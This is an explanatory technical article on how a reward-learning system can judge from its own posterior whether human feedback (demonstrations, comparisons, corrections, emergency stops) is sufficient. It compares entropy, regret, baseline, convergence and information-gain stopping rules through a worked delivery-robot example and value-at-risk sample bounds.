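# Can a Learner Know When Human Feedback Is Sufficient? Certificates and the Assumptions They Need

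## Learning what a person wants from their feedback

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an AI system infers what a person wants from their feedback, such as demonstrations of a task, choices between alternatives, corrections, or presses of a stop button. At some point the system has to stop collecting feedback and act. Can it establish from its own data that it has enough feedback, and what must be true for that conclusion to be correct?

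Designers turn to feedback because people find it hard to write down what they want. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could state the exact weights. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. Showing someone how to drive is much easier than specifying those weights. The problem of inferring goals from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, which Abbeel and Ng credit to Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

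### States, policies and regret

Nearly all of this work uses a mathematical model called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (a state is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, such as where a robot is standing), a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and the robot's action. A reward function R gives each state a number, higher for states the person likes more. A policy π is a rule for what the robot does in each state.

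A robot that follows a policy passes through a sequence of states, called a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Actions can have chance outcomes, so a fair score for a policy is its expected return, the average return over the trajectories it might produce. Regret is the expected return of the best possible policy minus that of the learner's policy, with both measured by the person's true reward function.

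A learner can have zero regret without having found the true reward function, because infinitely many reward functions can explain any one optimal policy. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore judge a learned reward function by the regret of the policy it leads to, rather than by how far its values are from the true ones.

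Most authors also assume that the reward is linear:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ is the feature map, a list of k measurable properties of a state, and w is a list of weights for how much each property matters. In the driving case, one feature might record whether the car has just hit something and another whether it is in the middle lane. The learner knows φ and has to infer w. Brown and Niekum call the linearity assumption unrestrictive because a feature can be any function of the state, however complex. This is fair as long as the list includes the properties the person cares about. Linearity also makes the arithmetic easy. The return of a trajectory is w·Φ, where Φ holds the discounted total of each feature along it, so two trajectories with the same totals have the same return.

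### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door by a short route, which takes 2 minutes and crosses 2 units of lawn, or by a long route, which takes 5 minutes and crosses none. The features are minutes and lawn, and there is no discounting. The robot's designers consider two reward functions possible. R1 penalizes only minutes, so its weights are (−1, 0). R2 also penalizes each unit of lawn as much as 3 minutes, so its weights are (−1, −3).

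| Route | Minutes | Lawn crossed | Score under R1 | Score under R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | −2 | −8 |
| Long | 5 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The short route earns 3 more reward than the long route under R1 and 3 less under R2. Choosing the wrong route therefore gives a regret of 3 whichever reward function is true. Both routes deliver the parcel, so the comparison needs no feature for delivery.

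### How a choice becomes evidence

To learn from what a person does, the robot needs a human model: an assumed link between the person's reward function and the feedback that person gives. The usual one is the Boltzmann model. It makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to the exponential of its value v(c):

P(c) = exp(β·v(c)) / Σ exp(β·v(c′))

The sum runs over all the options c′ that the person could have chosen, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they become nearly certain to pick the best option.

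With two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(v(A) − v(B))))

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two values. For a person whose reward function is R1, the short route's value is 3 higher, so they pick it 57% of the time if β is 0.1, 82% if β is 0.5 and 95% if β is 1. Developers use the same formula to train the reward models behind chatbots, and chess federations use a rescaled version of it to rate players.

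*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann model by supposing we know only that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin ε of the best available. Of all the probability distributions consistent with this, the Boltzmann model has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the least further information. A larger ε gives a smaller β. This is a decent reason to use the model when we know nothing else about a person's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that people actually err this way.

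### Four kinds of feedback as choices between trajectories

A comparison is plainly a choice, but pressing the stop button doesn't look like one, and a reward function that scores trajectories cannot score a button press. Jeon and colleagues handle this by first listing the options the person was choosing from, including ones nobody mentioned, such as doing nothing. They then map each option to a robot trajectory, using what they call a grounding function, so that the Boltzmann model applies as before. They call any feedback that fits this pattern a reward-rational choice.

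| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What the choice implies | On the delivery job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any trajectory | The one shown is at least as good as every other | The person steers the robot along the long route |
| Comparison | One of two trajectories on display | The chosen one is better | The person sees both routes and picks the long one |
| Correction | The robot's trajectory or a changed one | The changed one is better | The person pushes the robot off the lawn |
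| Emergency stop | Pressing the button or letting the robot go on | Halting here is better than going on | The person halts the robot at the edge of the lawn |

Demonstrations carry a lot of information because each one outranks many alternatives. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of feedback in a small test environment, allowing five pieces of a single kind each time. Demonstrations left the smallest range of possible weights and emergency stops the largest. But nobody shows the demonstrator a list of alternatives, so the learner has to assume one, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the options can make the inference worse. In practice, the learner usually breaks a demonstration into steps and treats each action as a separate Boltzmann choice. The value of an action is then its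 Q-value, the expected return if the robot takes that action now and behaves optimally from then on.

Corrections come in two versions. Jeon and colleagues consider every push the person could have given the robot's arm, and work out for each push how the rest of the motion would smoothly bend to follow it. Larian and colleagues use a simpler form, with just the corrected trajectory set against the original. For an emergency stop, both papers compare the robot's planned trajectory with one that is identical up to the moment of the press and then stands still for the remaining time. (On the delivery job, standing still also leaves the parcel undelivered. A robot that learns from stops would need a third feature to register that.)

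If the person never errs, which is the limit of very large β, each choice becomes an inequality:

w·(Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0

Suppose the person chooses the long route. The feature totals are (5, 0) for the long route and (2, 2) for the short one, so the difference is (3, −2) and the inequality is 3w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 0. With the weight on minutes fixed at −1, the weight on lawn must be −1.5 or lower, which means the person considers a unit of lawn at least as bad as 1.5 minutes of travel. This rules out R1 but keeps R2 and every other reward function that meets this condition. Each further choice can rule out more weights.

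### Bayes' rule for reward functions

Real people do err, so one choice should shift the learner's probabilities without settling the matter. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard way to do this. The learner starts with a prior, P(R), which gives each reward function a probability before any feedback arrives. The human model supplies P(D | R), the probability that a person with reward function R would have given the feedback D. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

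P(R | D) = P(D | R)·P(R) / P(D)

In the delivery job, suppose the learner starts with even odds on R1 and R2, and β is 0.5. The person picks the long route. Someone with R2 would do that 82% of the time and someone with R1 only 18% of the time, so the posterior probability of R2 rises from 50% to 82%. A second choice of the long route raises it to 95%. If the person then picks the short route, it falls back to 82%. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the choices, which assumes that the choices are independent given the reward function. Different kinds of feedback can be combined in the same way, and each kind can have its own β.

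Ramachandran and Amir wanted a whole distribution over reward functions because several can explain the same behaviour. In their example of a small process with four states and one observed policy, a high reward at any of three different states would explain the policy equally well. An algorithm that returns a single reward function has to pick one of these explanations, and its output doesn't show that there were others. Their method also tolerates an expert who makes mistakes, but it assumes that the expert is pursuing reward (and not, say, exploring) and follows a fixed policy.

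The prior is also a modelling choice. They suggest a uniform prior when there is no other information, one concentrated near zero when most states probably carry no reward, and one that favours very high and very low values when the task has a few goal states.

The denominator P(D) is a short sum when there are two candidate reward functions, but it is hard to compute when the weights are continuous. Ramachandran and Amir avoid computing it by sampling. Their algorithm walks at random from one reward function to a neighbouring one and accepts or rejects each step based on the ratio of their posterior probabilities, in which P(D) cancels out. If the walk runs long enough, it visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability, and the learner keeps the visited ones as a sample.

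They also proved that the policy with the lowest expected regret is the one that is optimal for the average reward function under the posterior. Before any feedback, the average of R1 and R2 has a penalty of 1.5 minutes per unit of lawn, so both routes score −5 and either choice has an expected regret of 1.5. After two choices of the long route, the average penalty rises to nearly 2.9 minutes per unit. The short route now scores about −7.7, so the robot should take the long one, and its expected regret falls to 0.14.

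### The learner, the teacher and the tester

A value of 0.14 may be low enough to stop, though there is still a 5% chance that the robot is wasting three minutes on every delivery. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) have the learner judge whether it has received enough demonstrations to be confident, at a level the person sets, that its regret is small. Larian, Belsare and colleagues extend this question to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*.

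A teacher must instead decide what to show. Brown and Niekum assume a teacher who already knows the true weights and looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that brings the learner's regret below a threshold. The choice matters a good deal. In their six-cell grid, one good demonstration leaves open whether grey and white cells have the same reward, while another, starting from the top right corner, gives as much information about the weights as the complete optimal policy would. Likewise, someone who wants the lawn spared should demonstrate on a job where sparing it takes longer. If the lawn-free route were also the fastest, taking it would not help the robot tell R1 from R2.

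*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) studies how an outside tester can check whether a finished system is aligned with a person's values. It compares the task to writing a driver's test. The test is a short list of questions that any robot can take, with limits on how often a bad robot passes or a good one fails. The paper proves that an exact test exists for a robot that acts optimally for some linear reward function, provided the robot and the human share the same features. The tester can ask such a robot for its reward weights, its reward in particular states, or its preferences between trajectories. If the tester can only ask which action the robot would take, exact verification is impossible.

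The learner's question is whether the feedback it has received is sufficient. Trinh and colleagues argue that robots should answer this themselves, since people often struggle to tell by inspecting a policy or a learned reward function whether it matches what they meant. The teacher knows the true reward function, and the tester can at least consult the person who holds it, but the learner has only its posterior. It computed that posterior from the feedback using a feature map, a human model and a prior that its designers chose.

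## What counts as sufficient feedback

A learner that has only its posterior needs a test for when to stop asking for feedback. Researchers have proposed at least five, and they can give different results on the same feedback.

| Rule | The learner stops when |
|---|---|
| Entropy or volume | it has pinned down the reward function |
| Regret | it is confident that its regret is small |
| Baseline | it is confident that its policy beats a known one by a set margin |
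| Convergence | its policy has stopped changing |
| Information gain | the best remaining question costs more than it would teach |

### Pinning down the reward function

The most literal reading of "enough" is that the learner knows the reward function. Entropy measures how far it is from that. If the candidate reward functions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

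Entropy is 0 bits when one candidate has all the probability and 1 bit when two candidates have even odds. In the delivery job, it starts at 1 bit, falls to 0.69 when the person picks the long route once, and falls to 0.28 when they pick it again. If the person never errs, the learner can instead measure the volume of the set of weights that satisfy every inequality from the feedback. The weights are scaled to a fixed length so that this volume is finite.

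Neither measure depends on how the learner will use the reward function. Suppose a delivery robot is unsure about ten independent yes-or-no questions, with even odds on each, so the entropy is 10 bits. Feedback that settles nine of them reduces the entropy by 90%, to 1 bit, whichever question remains. If the remaining question is whether the person minds the robot crossing the lawn, the robot still has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong route, but if it concerns something that never comes up on a delivery, there is nothing more the robot needs to learn.

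After a perfectly reliable person picks the long route, the penalty for a unit of lawn can still be anything from 1.5 minutes upwards. The long route is optimal for every penalty in that range, so the robot can have zero regret even though its uncertainty about the reward has no upper limit.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two aims that lead to different stopping points. A scientist who wants to understand what motivates a mouse in a maze cares about the reward function itself, so entropy is a sensible measure. Someone who wants a good policy may need no more feedback about a state once the learner knows which action is better there. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, take a middle position, in which the designer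 picks a purpose, such as ranking trajectories, and a score for how well two reward functions agree on it. Once any two reward functions drawn from the posterior agree, more questions are of no use. They report gains of up to 85% over choosing questions by information gain when learning rewards that transfer to new domains.

Brown and Niekum point out another defect of volume. If two actions are equally good in some state and the person demonstrates both, the two inequalities combine into an equation. The weights that satisfy it form a flat slice with zero volume, so the learner would stop with apparent certainty, no matter how many reward functions remained on the slice.

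Measuring uncertainty by how unpredictable the person's actions are has the opposite defect. Bajgar and colleagues show this in a gridworld with a jail that the agent can't leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so a Boltzmann expert picks among them at random, and no number of demonstrations makes its choices predictable. An earlier method for choosing questions keeps requesting demonstrations from the jail forever.

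### Small regret with stated confidence

Trinh and colleagues define sufficiency by performance:

P(regret(π, R*) ≤ ε | D) ≥ α

Here π is the learner's policy, R* is the person's true reward function and D is the feedback so far. The designer chooses the tolerated regret ε and the confidence α. The learner doesn't know R*, so it treats R* as a draw from its posterior. Bajgar and colleagues use the same condition, with δ in place of 1 − α, and call a policy that meets it probably approximately correct.

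In the delivery job, let ε be 1 minute. The long route meets that limit only under R2, so the probability in the formula is the posterior probability of R2. Two choices of the long route bring it to 95.3%, which is enough for α = 0.95. Three bring it to 98.9%, so a designer who wants 99% needs a fourth. The condition also handles the robot with ten uncertainties correctly, since the robot keeps asking when its remaining uncertainty is about the lawn and stops when it is about something that never comes up.

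The 95% condition works less well when a small remaining doubt concerns a serious mistake. After two choices of the long route, the robot has a 4.7% chance of being wrong. If that mistake wasted 300 minutes instead of 3, the expected regret would be 14 minutes, yet the condition would still hold, because it limits the probability that regret exceeds ε but not the size of the excess. A designer who worries about this can raise α or put a separate limit on expected regret.

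Regret is also usually an average over starting states, so it can hide a bad result from a rare starting state. Bajgar and colleagues therefore consider a stricter condition, which requires the robot's action in every state to lose less than ε(1 − γ) compared with the best action there. The discounted losses over the whole trajectory then add up to less than ε, wherever the robot starts. With γ = 0.9, each action must lose less than a tenth of ε.

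*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses minimax regret instead of probabilities. The method finds each policy's largest regret under any reward function still consistent with the feedback, and chooses the policy for which this maximum is smallest. A learner could stop when that policy's maximum regret falls below ε. This rule would need no prior, but the feedback would have to rule reward functions out completely. A Boltzmann person with reward function R1 sometimes picks the long route by mistake, so R1 always remains possible, and the maximum regret of either route stays at 3 however often the person picks the long one.

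### Giving regret a scale

A limit of 1 minute made sense only because the weight on minutes was fixed at −1. In general, rewards have no natural unit: doubling them all doubles the regret too, so a threshold of, say, 0.5 means nothing by itself. Trinh and colleagues solve this by dividing the regret by that of a policy that acts at random. They call the result the normalised expected value difference:

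nEVD(π, R) = (V*(R) − V(π, R)) / (V*(R) − V(random, R))

V*(R) is the best achievable expected return under R, and the other two terms are the expected returns of the learner's policy and the random one. A value of 0 means the learner's policy is optimal, 1 means it is as good as acting at random, and anything above 1 means it is worse than random. Rescaling the rewards does not change the value.

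A robot that picks its route at random scores −3.5 on average under R1, where the best score is −2, and −6.5 under R2, where the best is −5, so its regret is 1.5 under both. The wrong route has a regret of 3, so its nEVD is 3/1.5 = 2, and the right route's is 0.

However, the scale depends on how badly a random policy can do. If the delivery job had a third route that took 50 minutes and crossed no lawn, nobody would choose it, but the random policy would take it a third of the time. Its regret would rise to 17 under R1 and 16 under R2, and the same 3-minute mistake would have an nEVD of about 0.18 or 0.19. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot could then declare sufficiency before receiving any feedback. Normalising also hides the size of the mistake. With only two routes, the wrong one always scores 2, whether the mistake loses 3 minutes or 300.

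### Beating a baseline

Sometimes a robot arrives with a default policy that is safe but mediocre. Trinh and colleagues offer a second definition of sufficiency for this situation, in which the learner must be confident that it beats the default by a set percentage:

improvement = (V(π, R) − V(base, R)) / V(base, R)

Beating a baseline doesn't show the learner how much it could still improve. A poor policy looks good if the baseline is poor enough. If the baseline is already optimal, as the long route is under R2, no policy can beat it, and the robot will ask for feedback indefinitely despite having zero regret.

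The percentage also depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Suppose that R1 is true, the baseline is the long route and the robot has learned to take the short one. The robot scores −2 and the baseline scores −5, so dividing the gain of 3 by −5 gives an "improvement" of −60%. Adding 20 points for completing the delivery changes no decision, but the scores become 18 and 15 and the improvement becomes +20%. A designer who uses this rule needs a reward scale with a meaningful zero and a baseline with a positive score. nEVD avoids the problem here because the 20 points cancel out of both differences.

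### A policy that has stopped changing

The convergence rule comes from supervised learning, where training often stops when results level off. In the version that Trinh and colleagues used for comparison, the learner stops when its policy has stayed the same over p consecutive demonstrations. This takes little computation, because the learner needs only its current best guess at the reward function, not the whole posterior.

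Suppose the person demonstrates five deliveries on streets with no lawns. R1 and R2 give identical scores to every route there, so the odds remain even and the policy doesn't change. With p = 5 the robot stops, and on the first street with a lawn it has a 50% chance of going the wrong way. Under the regret rule it would have kept asking. Testing the policy on held-back demonstrations would not help either, because those deliveries would also be on streets without lawns.

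The rule can also err in the other direction. If two routes are equally good, small shifts in the best guess can switch the robot back and forth between them, and the robot keeps asking even though its regret is zero.

### When another question costs more than it teaches

A learner that can choose its own questions has another option, which is to consider whether the next one is worth asking. In 2019 Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed a rule based on information gain, the amount by which the learner expects an answer to reduce the entropy of its posterior. For a question Q with answer q, this equals

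I(Q) = H(q) − average over w of H(q | w)

The first term is how unsure the learner is about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be when answering. A robot that doesn't subtract the second term may ask whether someone prefers it to move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A popular earlier method has a worse problem. Bıyık and colleagues prove that one of its optimal questions offers the person the same trajectory twice.

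Each question also has a cost c(Q), such as the person's time. The learner stops when no question has a gain that covers its cost:

max over Q of [I(Q) − c(Q)] < 0

In the delivery job, asking the person to choose a route gains 0.31 bits at first, 0.19 after they have picked the long route once, and 0.06 after they have picked it twice. If the robot asks only when a question gains more than 0.1 bits, it asks twice and stops.

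Bıyık and colleagues prove that the optimal time to stop is when the best single question has a negative net value. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a series of questions yields no more information in total than the sum of what each would yield if asked now. Any series would therefore have a negative net value too.

That holds for a series fixed in advance, but a learner that decides after each answer whether to continue can do better. Suppose the robot has seen the person choose the long route twice, and each question carries a penalty of 0.07 bits. A third question would gain only 0.06 bits, so the robot stops under the rule. But there is a 21% chance that the person would pick the short route, and a fourth question would then gain 0.19 bits. Asking a third question, and a fourth only if the person picks the short route, gains about 0.10 bits on average, against an average penalty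 of 0.085. The journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), acknowledges that information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, the property that would guarantee good results from choosing one question at a time, but it keeps the stopping theorem.

A bigger concern is that both sides of the rule are in bits, which don't measure how much time a wrong route wastes. After the person has chosen the long route twice, the robot will take it on the next delivery however they answer a third question. That answer provides 0.06 bits of information but, by itself, saves no time. The gain would also be 0.06 bits if the wrong route wasted 300 minutes, provided the person's choices were just as noisy.

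The designer must also set the cost of a question, in bits. In the journal version's experiments, the cost was lower for questions in which one feature differed much more than the rest, since those are easier to interpret. To set the overall level of the cost, the researchers simulated 100 users with known reward weights and found the cost at which the robot would stop just as its estimates levelled off. Using the average of those costs, the robot stopped at close to the best time in tests on 100 new simulated users. This works if real users resemble the simulated ones, but the researchers chose the stopping point using simulated users whose true rewards they already knew.

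### Comparing the rules in a gridworld

In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards* (2025), Larian and colleagues tested three of these rules in a five-by-five gridworld, a simulated board on which a robot moves from square to square. The learner did not choose its feedback. It received up to 15 demonstrations, or up to 40 comparisons, corrections or emergency stops. The researchers averaged its learning curves over 20 random seeds.

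The regret rule required 95% confidence that nEVD was below a threshold. The convergence rule required the policy to stay the same for between one and five steps. For the entropy rule, they converted entropy into a confidence score:

F = (H_max − H) / (H_max − H_min)

H_max and H_min are the highest and lowest entropies that they saw in calibration runs, and the learner stops when F passes a threshold.

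The table shows each rule's F1 score, averaged over a range of thresholds. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the learner stops too early or fails to stop once it has enough feedback.

| Rule | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret (nEVD) | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Convergence | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

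The regret rule did best on three of the four kinds of feedback. Larian and colleagues say it did better than the entropy rule because the robot often had a good policy while the reward function was still very uncertain. After four demonstrations, the upper bound on the robot's regret had fallen almost to zero.

This supports the regret rule, but less strongly than the ranking suggests. The entropy thresholds ran from 0.05 to 0.6, but the average confidence score in the plots stayed below 0.3 for every kind of feedback, so the learner would rarely have stopped at the higher settings. The nEVD thresholds ran from 0.1 to 1.5, and above 1 even a policy worse than random can count as sufficient. Every score in the table outside the demonstrations column is poor.

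All three rules did badly with emergency stops. Convergence scored only slightly higher than regret, 0.07 to 0.05. The stops changed the posterior so little that the policy sometimes stayed the same for several steps, and the learner then declared sufficiency while its regret was still high. The regret bound never settled. The low scores are partly due to the measure itself, since F1 doesn't count correct decisions to keep asking. If 40 emergency stops are too few, a learner that never declares sufficiency is right every time but scores zero. F1 also penalizes stopping too early and asking for too much feedback equally, which few people would accept for a robot near a staircase.

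### A teacher's sufficient set

In machine teaching, the study of how to choose the best examples for a learner, the teacher can determine without probabilities whether the demonstrations are sufficient. In Brown and Niekum's method, the teacher first works out the best policy for the true reward weights, then finds every set of weights for which that policy is optimal, which they call the policy's behavioural equivalence class. A list of inequalities defines this class, and each possible demonstration conveys some of them. The teacher repeatedly picks the demonstration that conveys the most remaining inequalities and stops when all have been conveyed. Any reward function that fits the chosen demonstrations then leads to zero regret, unless it gives every state the same reward.

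Brown and Niekum compared their method with an earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes, in which the teacher picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of possible weights. On 20 random nine-by-nine grids, the volume method stopped after an average of 8.5 demonstrated actions, even with ten million sample points for estimating the volume, and the learner then chose wrongly in 19% of states. Brown and Niekum's method averaged 17.2 actions, and the learner chose wrongly in 0.7% of states. Their method also took about one second, while the volume method took nearly three hours.

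A set of feedback that is sufficient in one environment may not be sufficient in another. In their 2026 work on machine teaching, Larian and colleagues have the teacher first choose a few environments that reveal different things about the reward, then choose feedback within them. When they held back 10 of 50 grid layouts for testing, learners taught this way had zero regret on the unseen layouts with every kind of feedback. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left substantial regret. In a second test world, with pools of lava, random emergency stops taught the learner more than random comparisons did. The stops clustered just before the lava, while the two trajectories in a random comparison seldom differed in whether they touched it.

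The learner can't run these algorithms, because the first step needs the true weights. But if it knows that the person is teaching, it can use that fact. Brown and Niekum give a form of Bayesian inference that favours reward functions for which the demonstrations would have been good teaching examples. This narrows the posterior, but it assumes that the person chose the demonstrations to teach, which is false if they were just doing the job.

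In the delivery job, a teacher who knows that R2 is true can stop after choosing the long route once, because the robot will now take that route. But at that point the robot assigns R2 a probability of only 82%, so it has to ask again if the required confidence level is 95%.

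## How a learner computes its own sufficiency certificate

With two candidate reward functions, the delivery robot can calculate its confidence directly from the posterior. With continuous weights there are infinitely many candidates, and no simple formula gives the probability that the robot's regret is small, so Trinh and colleagues estimate it by sampling. The underlying bound comes from Brown and Niekum's *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which showed how to bound a policy's regret when demonstrations are the only evidence about the reward. Their companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), used the bound as a stopping rule in one small example. Trinh and colleagues normalised the regret and tested the rule much more widely.

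### From sampled rewards to a stopping rule

The method uses value-at-risk, a risk measure from finance. The 95% value-at-risk of an uncertain loss is the level that the loss has a 95% probability of not exceeding. Here the loss is the robot's nEVD, its regret as a fraction of a random policy's regret. If the 95% value-at-risk is at most ε, the nEVD is at most ε with at least 95% probability, which is the definition of sufficiency with α = 0.95.

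After each new demonstration, the learner does the following:

1. It updates its posterior and draws n reward functions from it by a random walk, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed.
2. It takes the most probable reward function and computes the best policy for it. This is the policy it would use if it stopped now.
3. For each sampled reward function, it computes the best achievable return, the return of its own policy and the return of a random policy. These three numbers give one value of the nEVD.
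4. It sorts the n values from smallest to largest.
5. It picks a value a little above the 95th percentile, to allow for sampling error. This value is the bound.
6. If the bound is at most ε, it declares sufficiency. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

Steps 3 to 5 work for any policy, not just the one from step 2. Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that arrives with a factory policy for lifting an average patient out of bed. An experienced person demonstrates the lift for a patient with a back injury, and the robot uses the demonstrations to bound how far its factory policy falls short.

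If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations or change its policy. In one small grid, a single demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. Brown and Niekum started from the policy for the most likely reward function, then repeatedly changed whichever single action lowered the 99% value-at-risk most. The final policy avoided red cells entirely. Under their stopping rule, a robot that still can't meet the threshold after a maximum number of demonstrations reports failure.

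### Why the learner needs at least 59 samples

Step 5 guards against an unlucky sample. Suppose the true 95% value-at-risk is 0.4. Then about one in twenty sampled reward functions should give an nEVD above 0.4, but a small sample may contain none of these, in which case even its largest value will be too low.

Let Z₁ ≤ Z₂ ≤ … ≤ Zₙ be the sorted values from n independent samples. Each sample has probability α of falling below the true value-at-risk. The j-th smallest value is at or above the true value-at-risk if no more than j − 1 samples fall below it, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that:

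P(VaR ≤ Zⱼ) = Σ C(n, i)·αⁱ·(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, j − 1

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. For 95% confidence, the learner needs the smallest j that makes this sum at least 0.95.

The most cautious choice is the largest value, with j = n. The sum then covers every case except the one in which all n samples fall below the value-at-risk, so it equals 1 − αⁿ. With α = 0.95, the condition is

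1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The learner therefore needs at least 59 independent samples to bound the 95% value-at-risk with 95% confidence. With fewer, even the largest sampled regret does not provide a bound at that confidence level. At the same confidence level, the minimum is 29 samples for the 90% value-at-risk and 299 for the 99%.

| Independent samples | 95th percentile of the sample | Value that gives 95% confidence |
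|---|---|---|
| 58 | 56th smallest | None |
| 59 | 57th | 59th |
| 100 | 95th | 99th |
| 1,000 | 950th | 962nd |

These samples are reward functions, so the learner can draw more of them without asking the person for more demonstrations or taking any of their time. Drawing more takes computing time and makes the estimate of the value-at-risk more precise, but it doesn't reduce the learner's uncertainty about what the person wants.

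The formula also requires independent samples, but successive steps of a random walk are similar. If all 59 samples were copies of one another, the confidence would be 5% instead of 95%. Brown and Niekum dealt with this by running the walk for 10,000 steps, discarding the first 100 and keeping every 20th step after that, which leaves 495 samples.

They also replaced the exact sum with a normal approximation, as does the pseudocode in Trinh and colleagues' appendix. For 1,000 samples, the approximation picks the 961st value instead of the 962nd, which hardly matters. For 28 samples, it accepts the largest value, although the true confidence is only 76%. The confidence level also applies to each check separately, so a learner that checks after every demonstration has repeated chances to stop because of an unlucky sample. With thousands of samples, a bound that is too low will usually be only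 slightly too low.

### The delivery robot's certificate

The delivery robot again starts by assigning equal probability to R1 and R2. If it plans to take the long route, its nEVD is 0 under R2 and 2 under R1, so its 95% value-at-risk is 0 if R2 has a probability of at least 95% and 2 otherwise.

Each time the person picks the long route, the learner multiplies the odds on R2 by exp(3β), because the two routes differ by 3 in value.

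| β | Choices of the long route | Odds on R2 | Probability of R2 | 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 to 1 | 0.953 | Pass |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 0.818 | Fail |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 to 1 | 0.953 | Pass |

With β = 1, one answer is enough instead of two. The only difference is the designer's assumption about how reliably people choose, so a β that is too high makes the robot stop too early.

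The passes in the table use the exact posterior, and a robot that samples from it would usually need to ask one more question before passing. With 1,000 samples, the 962nd value must be 0, so no more than 38 samples can be R1. When the probability of R2 is 0.953, the robot should expect about 47 R1 samples and has only about a 9% chance of drawing 38 or fewer. It would need roughly 20,000 samples for an even chance of passing. If β is 1 and the person picks the long route a second time, the probability of R1 falls to 0.25%, so the robot should expect two or three R1 samples in 1,000 and passes easily. The correction for sampling error matters most when the posterior only just meets the required confidence.

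### Guarantees that need a million demonstrations

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng gave a guarantee that uses no posterior at all. Their learner averages the feature totals over m demonstrated trajectories and looks for a policy with nearly the same averages. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, such a policy earns nearly as much as the expert whatever the weights are. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected return is no more than ε below the expert's if

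m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features, each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* later gave another algorithm with a guarantee of this kind.

Trinh and colleagues calculated how many demonstrations both guarantees require at 95% confidence, for gridworlds on which they had also run their own method:

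| Guarantee | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 1,624,056 | 406,014 | 180,451 | 101,504 | 64,963 |
| Syed and Schapire | 3,654,126 | 913,532 | 406,014 | 228,383 | 146,166 |

Their own sampling method needed orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations, but the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Abbeel and Ng's formula gives exactly the numbers in the first row when k = 4, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ε is the threshold in raw units of return. The thresholds for the sampling method, however, are fractions of a random policy's regret. If a random policy had a regret of 5 units, an nEVD of 0.1 would be a raw regret of 0.5, and the formula's requirement would fall from 1.6 million demonstrations to 64,963, which is still far more than anyone will give a robot.

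The numbers are so large partly because of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. It assumes only that each observation lies within a known range. With γ = 0.95, the discounted total of a feature can range from 0 to 20, and the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to (20/ε)². The formula doesn't account for how consistent the expert is, although one who drives much the same way every time would give a precise average after a few trajectories.

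The guarantee also covers every possible set of weights, including those that make the expert's behaviour absurd. It uses only the features the expert accumulated, not the alternatives the expert turned down. In the delivery job, the person's choice is informative because a faster route was available. Unlike an average of feature totals, the Boltzmann model takes that faster route into account.

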